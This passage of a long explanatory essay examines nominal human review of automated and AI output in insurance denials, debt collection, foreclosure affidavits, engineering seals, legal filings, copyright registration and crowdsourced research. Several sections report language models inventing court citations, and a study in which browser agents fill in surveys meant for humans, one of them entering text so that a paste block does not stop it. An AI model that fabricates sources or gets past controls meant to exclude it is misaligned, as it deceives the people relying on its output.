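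It is hard to say when software has made part of a decision. Suppose a program sorts claims into "probably fine" and "check this one", and a doctor reads the full file of every claim in the second group before deciding. The program influenced which patients faced a denial, but the doctor may have reached every conclusion independently. If Texas treats that as a partly automated denial, insurers will have to choose claims for review another way, perhaps at random. Otherwise, they will describe their software as a sorting tool. The state's insurance commissioner can audit how companies use these systems, and will probably have to decide which uses count as partly automated denials.

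State laws like these reach only part of the market because the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. These plans cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. For these workers, Drozd's reading of the plan may matter more than SB 1120, because ERISA makes promises in a plan document enforceable. An employer could respond by rewriting the plan so that it no longer promises a doctor's decision, which would at least be honest and let workers see what they were getting.

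Requiring a real review also changes which claims an insurer denies. By Cigna's figures for the nerve test, an insurer that had to spend $200 on each denial would go back to paying the claims. Patients would avoid surprise bills, but the plan would also pay for tests that helped no one. The former executive who devised PxDx defends it as a way to refuse unneeded care without hiring many more doctors. His argument justifies an automatic coverage rule that patients know about, but not putting a doctor's name on the letter.

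### Medicare's vendors and their clinicians

The American government is now testing the same combination of software and licensed signers. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in six states in January 2026, private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The treatments include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. When the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) announced the model in June 2025, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request.

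CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert. If a company keeps 15% of the savings, refusing a $4,000 treatment earns it $600, while a 15-minute review by a clinician paid $120 an hour costs $30. The company can easily afford a thorough review, so it has much less reason than Cigna had to save on the doctor's time. But it may prefer clinicians who agree with the software's refusals, because one who reads the whole file and then approves the treatment costs the company $630 more than one who signs the refusal in a second.

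CMS adjusts each company's payments for the quality of its work, and providers can resubmit a refused request or appeal. These safeguards will matter most if a company loses more money from a wrong refusal than it earns from a correct one. It would also help to know each company's override rate and how often appeals succeed, because a low override rate combined with many successful appeals would suggest a problem with the review.

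### A lawyer's name on a million letters

American courts faced a similar question about lawyers three decades earlier. A letter from a lawyer frightens debtors more than one from a collection agency, because it suggests that someone qualified has looked at the debt and may sue. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act therefore forbids collectors from falsely implying that a letter comes from a lawyer.

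In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court considered letters that carried the printed signature of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time for a collection agency. Jackson had approved the form letters and the general procedure, but he did not look at individual debtors' files. The agency's computer chose the recipients and sent about a million letters a year. Christ Clomon, who owed less than $10 for magazines, sued Jackson.

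The court held that the letters were misleading because Jackson had played almost no part in sending them to particular people. Designing the process was not enough, and under the ICO's draft guidance, configuring decision software is not enough either. Clomon's lawsuit exposed the arrangement by forcing Jackson to explain what he had done. But the damages were only $1,000, the most the Act allows an individual on top of actual losses. An agency that sends a million letters a year could treat a few such awards as a business expense, although class actions can cost more.

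The same court later accepted an honest alternative in *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005). A law firm had sent a collection letter on its letterhead but stated clearly that no attorney had personally reviewed the account, and the court found this lawful. The firm kept some of the force of its letterhead, but the debtor knew not to take it as a sign of an attorney's review.

Courts and regulators extended the idea, known as meaningful attorney involvement, from letters to lawsuits. In 2014, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm that had filed more than 350,000 collection suits there in about four years. The bureau alleged that support staff and software prepared the suits, and that one attorney had signed over 130,000 of them in two years. Working normal hours and doing nothing else, that attorney would have had less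 than two minutes for each suit.

This case was much easier to detect than Cigna's because the firm filed so many suits, each a public record with a signature on it. The firm argued that the bureau had no authority to regulate how lawyers practise, but a federal judge let the case go ahead in 2015. The firm then settled, agreeing to pay $3.1 million and to stop filing suits unless its attorneys had reviewed specific documents about the debt. No court ruled on how long the attorney had spent on the suits.

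The CFPB lost a similar case in 2018 over demand letters that the Ohio firm Weltman, Weinberg & Reis sent in high volume. The judge found that the firm's lawyers were meaningfully involved in the collection process, although they did not review every account before a letter went out. On this view, lawyers can contribute by vetting clients, setting checks and handling problems. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Clomon*, where the lawyer's approval of the procedure was not enough. An organisation defending light review of AI output will prefer the Ohio decision, but it would need to show that its lawyers did real work somewhere in the process.

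### Robo-signing

Around 2010, American mortgage companies were foreclosing on so many homes that they had employees sign court documents in bulk. In many states, a company that wanted to repossess a house had to give the court an affidavit in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the loan. One employee of GMAC Mortgage signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, which would allow about a minute for each in a 40-hour week.

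The signers were usually ordinary employees with a corporate title and did not need a professional licence. Their signatures had value because the affidavits were sworn. A lawyer defending a homeowner in Maine exposed the practice by questioning the GMAC employee under oath, and the employee admitted signing affidavits without personal knowledge of their contents. Notaries had also certified signatures they had not witnessed.

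GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large companies paused foreclosures soon after. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement also covered other abuses, and its servicing standards required affidavits to be based on personal knowledge and a review of the records. The president of DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, went to prison for five years over a scheme in which employees forged signatures on more than a million documents.

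The GMAC employee signed his own name to statements he hadn't checked, and the company faced the main consequences. At DocX, employees signed other people's names, so prosecutors could prove fraud without showing how carefully anyone had read a file.

Banks argued that the affidavits were a technical problem because most of the homeowners had stopped paying. Many had, and an organisation with very accurate AI might offer the same defence. But some files contained wrong amounts or did not establish who owned the loan, and a signer who never checked would miss these errors. The court also had to rely on the oath because it could not investigate every loan itself.

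### Borrowed names and engineers' seals

Since August 2019, the US Patent and Trademark Office has required applicants based abroad to use an American attorney. After a surge in fraudulent applications, it wanted someone accountable for their accuracy. The rule also created a market for attorneys' names, since a foreign filing agency could prepare thousands of applications and pay an American attorney a small fee to be named on them.

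The office's rules require the person named as the signer to enter the electronic signature personally. A practitioner who files a document also certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the claims in it have support. An attorney who lets an agency type the signature breaks the first rule even if the application is perfect, and that violation is easier to prove than a failure to think about the application.

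The practice is also visible in the public trademark register. If an attorney at a small firm suddenly appears on thousands of applications, the trademark office can ask who typed the signatures. It has reprimanded and suspended attorneys who lent their names in this way. It can also penalise the agencies, and in December 2021 it issued sanctions covering more than 15,000 applications filed by a firm in Shenzhen, partly over improper signatures. Applicants can therefore lose their filings because of a signature they knew nothing about, which gives honest businesses a reason to avoid suspiciously cheap agencies.

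Engineers work under a stricter standard called responsible charge. An engineer who seals a design must have directly controlled and personally supervised the work. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) bars members from signing plans not prepared under their direction and control. Licensing boards discipline engineers for plan stamping, which means selling a seal for someone else's finished drawings.

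The rule requires the professional to be involved from the start, when the important choices are still open. A reviewer who first sees a finished AI-generated bridge design has to work out which loads were assumed and which alternatives were rejected, whereas an engineer in responsible charge would have set those assumptions. Taken literally, the rule could prevent engineers from sealing an AI-generated design even if they had checked it carefully, because they had not directed its creation.

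In a 2024 opinion, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered the case of an engineer who used an AI drafting tool to produce design documents and sealed them after only a cursory review. The documents contained errors and lacked required safety features. The board concluded that the engineer's review fell short of responsible charge. It did not object to the use of AI, provided that the engineer directs and thoroughly checks the work.

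The best-known case about an engineer's seal arose from the 1981 collapse of two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, roughly doubling the load on a critical connection. The engineers' firm approved the drawings, but nobody there calculated whether the new connection would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of both the project engineer and the senior engineer whose seal was on the plans. The senior engineer argued that he had properly relied on others, but an appeals court rejected this in 1988 because an engineer who delegates work remains responsible for it.

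In this case, a physical failure revealed that nobody had done the check, and investigators could calculate exactly what the engineers should have found. A wrongly denied blood test leaves no such evidence unless the patient appeals.

### Invented citations

Court filings offer the most direct evidence of what happens when professionals sign AI output without reading it. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and quotations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of rulings on filings that contain such inventions, had recorded more than 500 worldwide by the end of 2025. He said that new cases had gone from a few a month to a few a day. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, not lawyers. The database also can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain inventions, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted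 filings there are.

In American federal courts, Rule 11 requires an attorney to sign every filing. The signature certifies that the legal arguments have support, to the best of the attorney's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The rule does not mention AI, but it applies to an argument drafted by AI in the same way as to one drafted by a junior colleague.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first case to attract wide attention, a New York lawyer signed a filing that a colleague at his firm had researched with ChatGPT. The colleague could not sign it himself because he was not admitted to practise in the federal court where the case, a passenger's injury claim, was pending. The lawyer who signed had not read the decisions the filing cited, and several of them did not exist. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm, in large part because they had stood by the decisions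 after the other side questioned them.

A Wyoming case, *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), distinguished more clearly between the lawyer who drafted a motion and those who only signed it. One lawyer used AI to draft a motion in which eight of the nine cited cases were invented. Two others had their names on it but had not read it. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each. Those two had not used the AI system or known about the false citations, but they were sanctioned because a lawyer who signs a motion has a personal duty to check it and can't meet that duty by trusting a colleague.

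Fines of this size are small compared with what a lawyer can save by not checking citations. If checking the citations in a motion takes two hours at $300 an hour, skipping the check on 20 motions saves $12,000. A lawyer who expected only one $1,000 fine in that time would still save $11,000. The damage to a lawyer's reputation is a stronger deterrent, and some judges have also imposed harsher formal penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama found that fines were not stopping the problem. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added the AI-generated citations, and the lawyer who signed the filings had not checked them.

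Invented citations are unusually easy to catch. The other side has a reason to look up every case, the search takes a minute, and whether a decision exists is not a matter of opinion. Like an error planted to test a reviewer, each one shows that the signer did not open the cited case. For the patients in Cigna's batches, no opposing lawyer read the doctor's work, and there was no public record to search.

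Lawyers may therefore respond to the sanctions by checking only that a case exists. A language model with access to a legal database can cite real decisions and still misstate what they held. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of fabricated quotations, many attributed to real cases, and said that the responsible attorney must personally read and verify every citation. An opponent can catch an invented quotation by searching the text of the decision, but a misleading summary of a real case may go unnoticed unless someone reads the whole opinion.

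## Human authorship and work sold as human-made

A court does not mind who drafted a legal brief, as long as the lawyer who signs it has checked it. Careful checking is not enough for copyright officials, prize juries and many buyers, because they care who made the work. A hired person can hide AI's role from them, sometimes with the client's knowledge. In those cases, the client already has the AI output and pays someone to make it count as human, so any deception is aimed at outsiders. In other cases, the client pays for human work and is deceived when the hired person secretly uses AI.

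### What American copyright protects

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), a report by the U.S. Copyright Office, concludes that copyright covers what a human author expressed in a work, even if the work also contains AI-generated material, but not the AI-generated material itself. Using AI as an aid does not affect protection. The Office judges each work individually and sets no minimum human share. It considers prompts alone insufficient for protection because they do not give the user enough control over the result. The Office explicitly based that conclusion on the technology available at the time, so it may have to revisit the question as AI systems follow instructions more closely.

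The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. He argued that he owned the rights because he owned the machine, much as an employer owns what its employees write. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. It pointed out that many provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only for human authors, such as the one that ends protection 70 years after the author's death. The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*), which ended the case. Because Thaler had said that no human took part in making the picture, the courts did not have to decide how much human work is enough for copyright.

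A second case concerns a picture that Jason Allen made with the image generator Midjourney, which won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, chose one of the results and edited it in Photoshop. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the picture because he would not exclude the AI-generated image from his claim, and he sued. The Office's lawyers compare Allen to someone who commissions a work in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Courts have held that a customer who describes to a programmer what the software should do is not an author of the software, and the lawyers argue that prompting is no different. This is one party's argument, and the case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

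If the Office is right, a company that generates a picture or a novel with prompts owns no copyright in it, so it has a reason to pay someone to add human authorship.

### Three commissions

Suppose a company uses AI to generate a novel, a picture and 2,000 short meditations. It then hires a typist to retype the novel, a painter to copy the picture in oils and an editor to turn the meditations into a book. It also signs contracts that transfer the freelancers' rights to the company, since it would not own those rights automatically.

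The typist's work earns no protection, even if it takes three weeks, because American copyright requires originality rather than effort and the typist has added nothing original. In a 1991 case cited in the Office's brief, a man assembled a set of maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them. An appeals court held that he could be the author because the printer only had to transcribe his expression. The typist also only transcribes, but no human author is giving the instructions. If the typist rewrote the dialogue and added a chapter, copyright would cover the new dialogue and chapter.

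The painter's case is closer. In 1951, an American federal appeals court protected engravings of old, unprotected paintings because the engravers had made their own choices about how to render them. It even suggested that a copyist's bad eyesight could produce enough variation. The same court was stricter in a 1976 dispute over a plastic copy of an antique toy bank, holding that trivial changes and manual skill were not enough. The painter could therefore probably protect a face with a new expression or a visibly different treatment of light, but not the composition. A competitor that obtained the original AI image could print it on posters without infringing. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the file secret, which gives it another reason not to mention the AI.

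The company would do better to hire the artist before using the AI. *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* (Ladhani, 2026) compares two copyright applications for AI images that began with a person's own work. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a picture by hand and had an image generator turn it into *Rose Enigma*, a realistic portrait of a cyborg with flowers growing out of her head. The US Copyright Office registered the human part because the drawing remained clearly recognisable. Ankit Sahni had an AI painting app apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to one of his photographs, and the Office refused registration because the photograph could no longer be distinguished in the result. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office accepted that people who start from their own work may have a stronger claim, because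 their contribution limits what the output can look like. A drawing that costs the company no more than the oil copy could therefore protect the outlines and composition of the final picture.

The editor could copyright the choice and order of the meditations. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes selection and arrangement as a viable path to copyright under the Copyright Office's report. The Office took this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book for which Kashtanova wrote the text and generated the images with Midjourney. It protected the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images. In January 2025, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* after its creator showed that he had selected and arranged the parts. Ladhani describes it as the first protected image made entirely of AI-generated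 material.

This protection is thin. If the editor picks 200 of the 2,000 meditations and orders them to follow a year of mourning, a competitor may not copy the sequence but may take any single meditation, and probably a dozen. Alphabetical order would not be protected, because it involves no creative choice, and neither would a selection of the best 200 made by a language model. The Office's lawyers also say that Allen did not become an author by choosing his favourite of the images offered to him, so the editor needs to do more than choose a favourite.

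Ladhani proposes that the Office ask what the person contributed, how much control they had, and whether the contribution is perceptible in the finished work. Under that test, the company could not get protection for the novel just by paying the typist more or having them work longer hours.

### What the applicant must disclose

Copyright arises as soon as a person creates a work, without registration. But the owner of an American work must register it before suing for infringement, and an owner who registers in time can claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful copying without proving any loss. An applicant must identify any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim, which takes only a few words. For the book of meditations, the company could claim "selection and arrangement" and exclude "AI-generated text". If it applied honestly for the retyped novel,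 it would have nothing to register.

The company might instead name the typist as the novel's author. The Office would probably believe it, since it examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it. In the early cases, the Office often learned of AI use by luck. Its 2023 guidance, reprinted in the Copyright Society's *The Copyright Office First Two AI Reports* (2025), describes applicants who did not mention AI on the form but named an AI system in the title or acknowledgements. Kashtanova at first received a registration for all of *Zarya of the Dawn* because the application did not mention that the images were AI-generated. Allen's application did not mention AI either, but the Office knew because his picture had been in the national news.

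Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about an important fact in an application faces a fine of up to $2,500. The larger risk is that a court will disregard the registration, which it must do if the applicant knew the information was wrong and the Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. In 2023, a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. The Supreme Court decided in 2022 that honest mistakes of fact or law do not invalidate a registration. The company that hired the typist could not use this defence, but a publisher that unknowingly bought an AI-written chapter from a freelancer could keep its registration. The chapter itself would still be unprotected.

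The lie is most likely to be discovered when the copyright is worth suing over. A defendant accused of copying the novel can ask for early drafts and question the typist under oath, as a lawyer in Maine questioned the GMAC employee who signed foreclosure affidavits. If nobody copies the novel, the false statement may never matter. Most books are never copied, but a company gains little from lying about them because registration is mainly useful in a lawsuit.

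### Whether copyright rewards concealment

*Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, contains the fullest argument that the human-authorship rule encourages producers to hide their use of AI. Producers already have a commercial reason to hide it. When the director of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* disclosed in 2023 that AI had generated the opening credits, the public reaction was so hostile that Marvel issued a statement playing down the role of AI. Participants in experiments also prefer art labeled "human-created", even when they cannot tell from the work itself whether a human made it. Copyright gives producers a second reason, because one that admits to using AI may lose its exclusive rights. The two reasons reinforce each other because copyright registrations are public, and anyone can search them for works with AI-generated parts.

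The argument is strong for the retyped novel, which has no copyright protection if the company tells the truth. It is weaker for works with a substantial human part. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and its lawyers put the figure in the thousands a year later. Those applicants could disclose the AI and still protect what people had added. The article also overstates what producers lose by being honest when it says that they cannot make money from works without copyright. Publishers sell Shakespeare's plays, and a streaming service could charge subscribers for a series with unprotected opening credits.

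The rule also encourages some companies to hire people who do real work. The company with 2,000 meditations hired an editor to get copyright protection, and the book was better for it. Otherwise, it might have published the meditations unedited. Whether the rule leads to real authorship or to false claims of it depends largely on how likely false claims are to be discovered.

The article defends requiring publishers to disclose AI authorship, even though the public tolerates ghostwriters and the law has never required publishers to disclose them. It argues that many people have strong ethical and aesthetic preferences for human work and regard hidden AI authorship as deceptive. It adds that art is a kind of exchange between people, through which readers learn about themselves and about what others are capable of. A ghostwritten memoir still offers that exchange because a person wrote it,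 even if that person isn't the named author.

That answer is only partly convincing. Someone who buys a footballer's memoir wants to know what the footballer thought, and may feel as cheated by an uninvolved ghostwriter as by a language model. The difference is clearer in copyright, because a ghostwriter creates protected expression and can transfer the rights to the celebrity, while a language model has no rights to transfer. The article's distinction between assistance and authorship is also useful. It depends on whether AI produced the creative heart of the work. By that standard, the oil copy of the AI picture is hidden AI authorship, even though a person made every brushstroke.

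The article proposes making lying riskier through the doctrine of copyright misuse, which lets a court refuse to enforce a copyright whose owner has abused it. Claiming material that belongs to the public could count as abuse. The company that registered the meditations as entirely human-written would then be unable to enforce its copyright even in the editor's selection and arrangement. This would deter large producers, who have the most to lose. It could also be harsh on a self-published author who misunderstood the registration form, so courts would need to distinguish lies from mistakes, as they already do when judging registrations.

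### Prizes, bookshops and a re-recorded song

Private organisations can set stricter rules than copyright law, and some have ruled out the easiest ways to qualify by adding a human. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, has required since 2023 that the human contribution to a work be meaningful and relevant to the category. If a producer hires a singer to perform an AI-written song, the singer can compete for a performance award, but the song can't compete for a songwriting award because the singer contributed only the performance.

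The Oscars were more permissive at first. Under the rules of April 2025, AI use neither helped nor harmed a film's chances, and voters were to consider how central a human was to the creative work. In May 2026, the film academy tightened the rules for the next awards. Only roles demonstrably performed by humans, with their consent, can now compete for acting awards, and screenplays must be human-authored. The academy can ask for more information about AI use. A producer would struggle to fake an acting performance, because a real one has footage and witnesses. A screenwriter who retyped an AI script would be much harder to catch, because the script would look the same as one the writer had composed.

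Amazon requires anyone who self-publishes a book to tell it if an AI tool created the text, images or translation. The content counts as AI-generated even if a person made substantial edits afterwards, so a publisher cannot avoid disclosure by hiring an editor. The EU's labelling rules, by contrast, include an exemption under which human review can remove the duty to label.

The publisher might avoid disclosure by reversing the order. Amazon does not require disclosure if a person created the content and used AI only to edit, refine or otherwise improve it. The publisher could therefore pay someone to write a clumsy first draft and then have a language model rewrite every sentence. Amazon might regard the result as AI-generated, but the publisher could plausibly argue that it was not. Publishers have little need for this trick, though, because Amazon relies on their own declarations and does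 not pass them on to buyers, so honest disclosure loses them few sales.

The British dance act Haven released the song **"I Run"** in October 2025, and it spread quickly on TikTok. Many listeners thought the vocalist was the British singer Jorja Smith, but Haven member Harrison Walker said he had used AI to transform his own voice. Streaming services removed the song in November after music industry bodies complained, and Billboard kept it off its charts. Haven then re-recorded it with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, and the new version entered the British charts.

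This resembles laundering because Haven hired a person after the AI version ran into trouble and kept the song's commercial momentum. But Aragon did sing the part, and Haven says it wrote the song itself. The complaints were also more about the resemblance to Smith than the use of AI. Smith's label, FAMM, objected to both versions and argued that the new one still exploited her work. Re-recording the vocal could not settle whether the song had taken something from Smith. If an AI system had copied elements of her style into the original, a singer who followed that recording closely could reproduce them without knowing.

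Under Hollywood writers' 2023 agreement with the studios, AI-generated text does not count as source material, and a studio must tell a writer if the material it hands over is AI-generated. This protects writers' pay, because a studio cannot generate a script and pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. But a writer who reworks an AI script can then receive credit for the original screenplay, and the audience, seeing a human name, has no way to know that a machine wrote the first version.

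### When the client is the one deceived

In 2025, several publications bought articles from a freelance journalist who called herself Margaux Blanchard. *Wired* ran her story about couples who held weddings in the video game Minecraft, and *Business Insider* ran two personal essays. Jacob Furedi, the editor of *Dispatch* magazine, became suspicious when she offered him a story about a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on mock death scenes. He could find no sign that the town existed. After the trade publication *Press Gazette* reported on the case in August, at least six outlets removed her work. *Business Insider* later deleted about 40 more essays under other suspicious names.

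It remains unclear who was behind the name. The editors had a pitch, a byline and an email correspondence, which are the usual signs of a human author, but none of these is hard to produce with a language model. *Wired* ran the Minecraft story through two AI-detection tools, and both indicated that a person had probably written it. The magazine grew suspicious when the writer could not provide the details its payment system required. It also admitted that the story had not gone through its normal fact-checking or a senior editor's review. Trying to phone one of the people quoted would probably have exposed the fraud, because the sources did not exist, but an AI-written article that quoted real people accurately would have passed the same check.

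Clients of large firms can have the same problem. The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system used to help penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report, published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version in October that disclosed its use of a generative AI system. It also refunded the last instalment of its fee.

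This case is less clear-cut than the freelance articles. According to the corrected version, the AI system ran on the department's own licensed software, so some officials may have known about it. Deloitte did not publicly say that AI had caused the errors, and the department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. But the department had paid for expert judgement, and nobody at either organisation had looked up the references before publication. Rudge found the errors because he knew the field and recognised that a colleague had not written the book attributed to her. Readers with less knowledge would have assumed from the firm's reputation that its consultants had read what they cited.

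A deceived client may pass on the deception in good faith. *Wired*'s readers believed they were reading a journalist's work, and a European publisher deceived as the magazine was could omit an AI label without knowing that one was required. The client can demand its money back, but that claim is worthless if the freelancer can't be traced. A client of a firm like Deloitte has a contract to rely on and can threaten the firm's reputation.

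### Crowd workers who use AI

Researchers also pay people specifically for human answers, recruiting them through crowdsourcing platforms where many people complete short tasks for small fees. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise texts. The estimate drew attention to the problem but is weak evidence of later behaviour. It came from 44 workers, and summarising is a task that language models do especially well.

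Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a more typical task. In July and August 2025, they paid 250 Americans to answer a survey about privacy and drones, which included several open-ended questions. They recruited 150 people on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 100 on Mechanical Turk. All had an approval rate above 98% on their platform. The five-minute survey paid $1.25, or $15 an hour. Separate groups received a ten-minute version, a request not to use AI, or a version that blocked copying and pasting.

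The researchers had told participants that their typing and clicks would be recorded. They suspected AI use if someone copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted text as many times as there were open-ended questions. They also counted anyone who admitted using AI. One participant pasted an answer containing "Ask ChatGPT", the text of a button in that program, and deleted those words before submitting.

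In the standard survey, this method flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure comes from only four of 50 people, so the true rate there could easily be half or double that. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. But about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which suggests that some of them were working together or that a few people controlled many accounts. The result therefore does not show that four in five ordinary workers on Mechanical Turk used AI.

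Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used AI. Checking for copying and pasting could wrongly flag someone who wrote their answers in a separate document, and it would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer. Asking people directly was unreliable too. Every participant on Prolific denied using AI, including the four in the standard survey whose copying and pasting suggested they had. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% of participants in the standard survey admitted using it, though some of them may have clicked at random.

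The suspected AI answers were longer and more polished, but also more alike. They did not reliably reflect what people thought. Among suspected AI users, 11.1% wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 29.6% of the other participants. Only 67.4% of suspected users got a reading question right that any current chatbot could answer, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin think these people probably used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

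### Why blocking AI did not always help

Blocking copy and paste seemed to reduce AI use on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants in that group may still have used it. They had to judge this by other signs, so the figure is not directly comparable with 83.7%. However, 29.4% of participants now gave useless answers. Some typed "yes" or "no" to open-ended questions, and one answered "traffic jam" to a question about combining data. Another 13.7% left no record of their typing, which suggests that they had disabled the survey's tracking.

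The restriction took away the participants' easiest way to produce a plausible answer, but it gave them no reason to think about the question, since they could still collect $1.25 by typing a single word. The researchers did not get the opinions they had paid for, though the restriction may have helped them a little, because a useless human answer is easier to spot than a fluent AI one.

On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from four people in 50 to none after participants were asked to promise not to use it. With such small groups, the difference could be due to chance, but Xu and Malkin recommend the request anyway because it takes almost no effort. Suspected use was no higher in the ten-minute survey, where the method flagged one person in 50.

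Detecting AI by its traces may become harder now that AI agents can operate a web browser. Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so their method could detect it, but Anthropic's Claude agent entered text without pasting and completed the survey even when pasting was blocked. The agents were often more open about AI use than the human participants. Gemini refused the survey in all 90 attempts, and Claude refused in all 30 attempts when the survey asked for people's own answers. Perplexity completed the survey 28 times and disclosed AI help in 27. Users could try to instruct an agent to lie, which the experiment did not test thoroughly.

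Researchers know that some crowd workers submit AI-written answers, but they disagree on what to do about it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them. Nearly all of the 44 had expected the problem, and 31 had taken precautions, usually a warning or an attention check. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

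Nearly two-thirds of the 44 researchers had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin's results cast doubt on that. The participants they suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Fast answers may still indicate carelessness, but a researcher who removes only the fastest participants could keep most of the AI-written answers. When researchers detected such answers, 56.8% excluded them, while 13.6% kept them in the data without special treatment.

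Crowd workers also do some of the checking that AI developers present as human. Of the 100 experienced researchers, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate what AI models produced. If those workers hand the task to a chatbot, the client records one model's evaluation of another as a human judgement. A company that pays outside reviewers by the item to meet a human-involvement rule takes the same risk, even if it wants substantive review and pays a fair price for it.

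## How often paid reviewers correct the AI

Even reviewers who don't hand the work to a chatbot may add little to it. The suspicion about hired reviewers assumes that they change little under the conditions of the job. Researchers have studied how recruiters, doctors, judges and programmers treat AI output, and most of these people made some changes, but they were much less good at making the right ones.

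### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran it in the summer of 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if the people they picked had done well.

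About a third of the participants decided without AI advice. Another third saw advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw advice from a "generic" one that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The participants followed the generic system's advice as often as the fair system's, whereas reviewers who corrected discrimination would have rejected the generic system's advice more often. They also often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

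The advice still affected who got chosen. Participants who decided alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. Those who used the fair system showed no preference for women, and those who used the generic system discriminated against them. The generic system also pushed choices against Italians. People can reject a biased system's advice almost half the time and still pass on its bias, because they don't reject the advice where it is biased. An inspector who knew only the override rate would think these participants were unusually independent reviewers.

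Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when following it would help. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. They overrode the advice partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggested that reviewers may also notice a biased recommendation and approve it anyway. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Training against automation bias would not address this. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and more feedback on whether its recommendations and their own decisions had turned out well.

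Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this loyalty is. The experiment involved only a few euros and 12 decisions, so it can't show how someone behaves after hundreds of cases in a day. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair for reviewers who see only a short list of traits and a grade. But the interviewees believed their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation, and the experiment gave them little chance to do so.

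### When the advice to doctors is wrong

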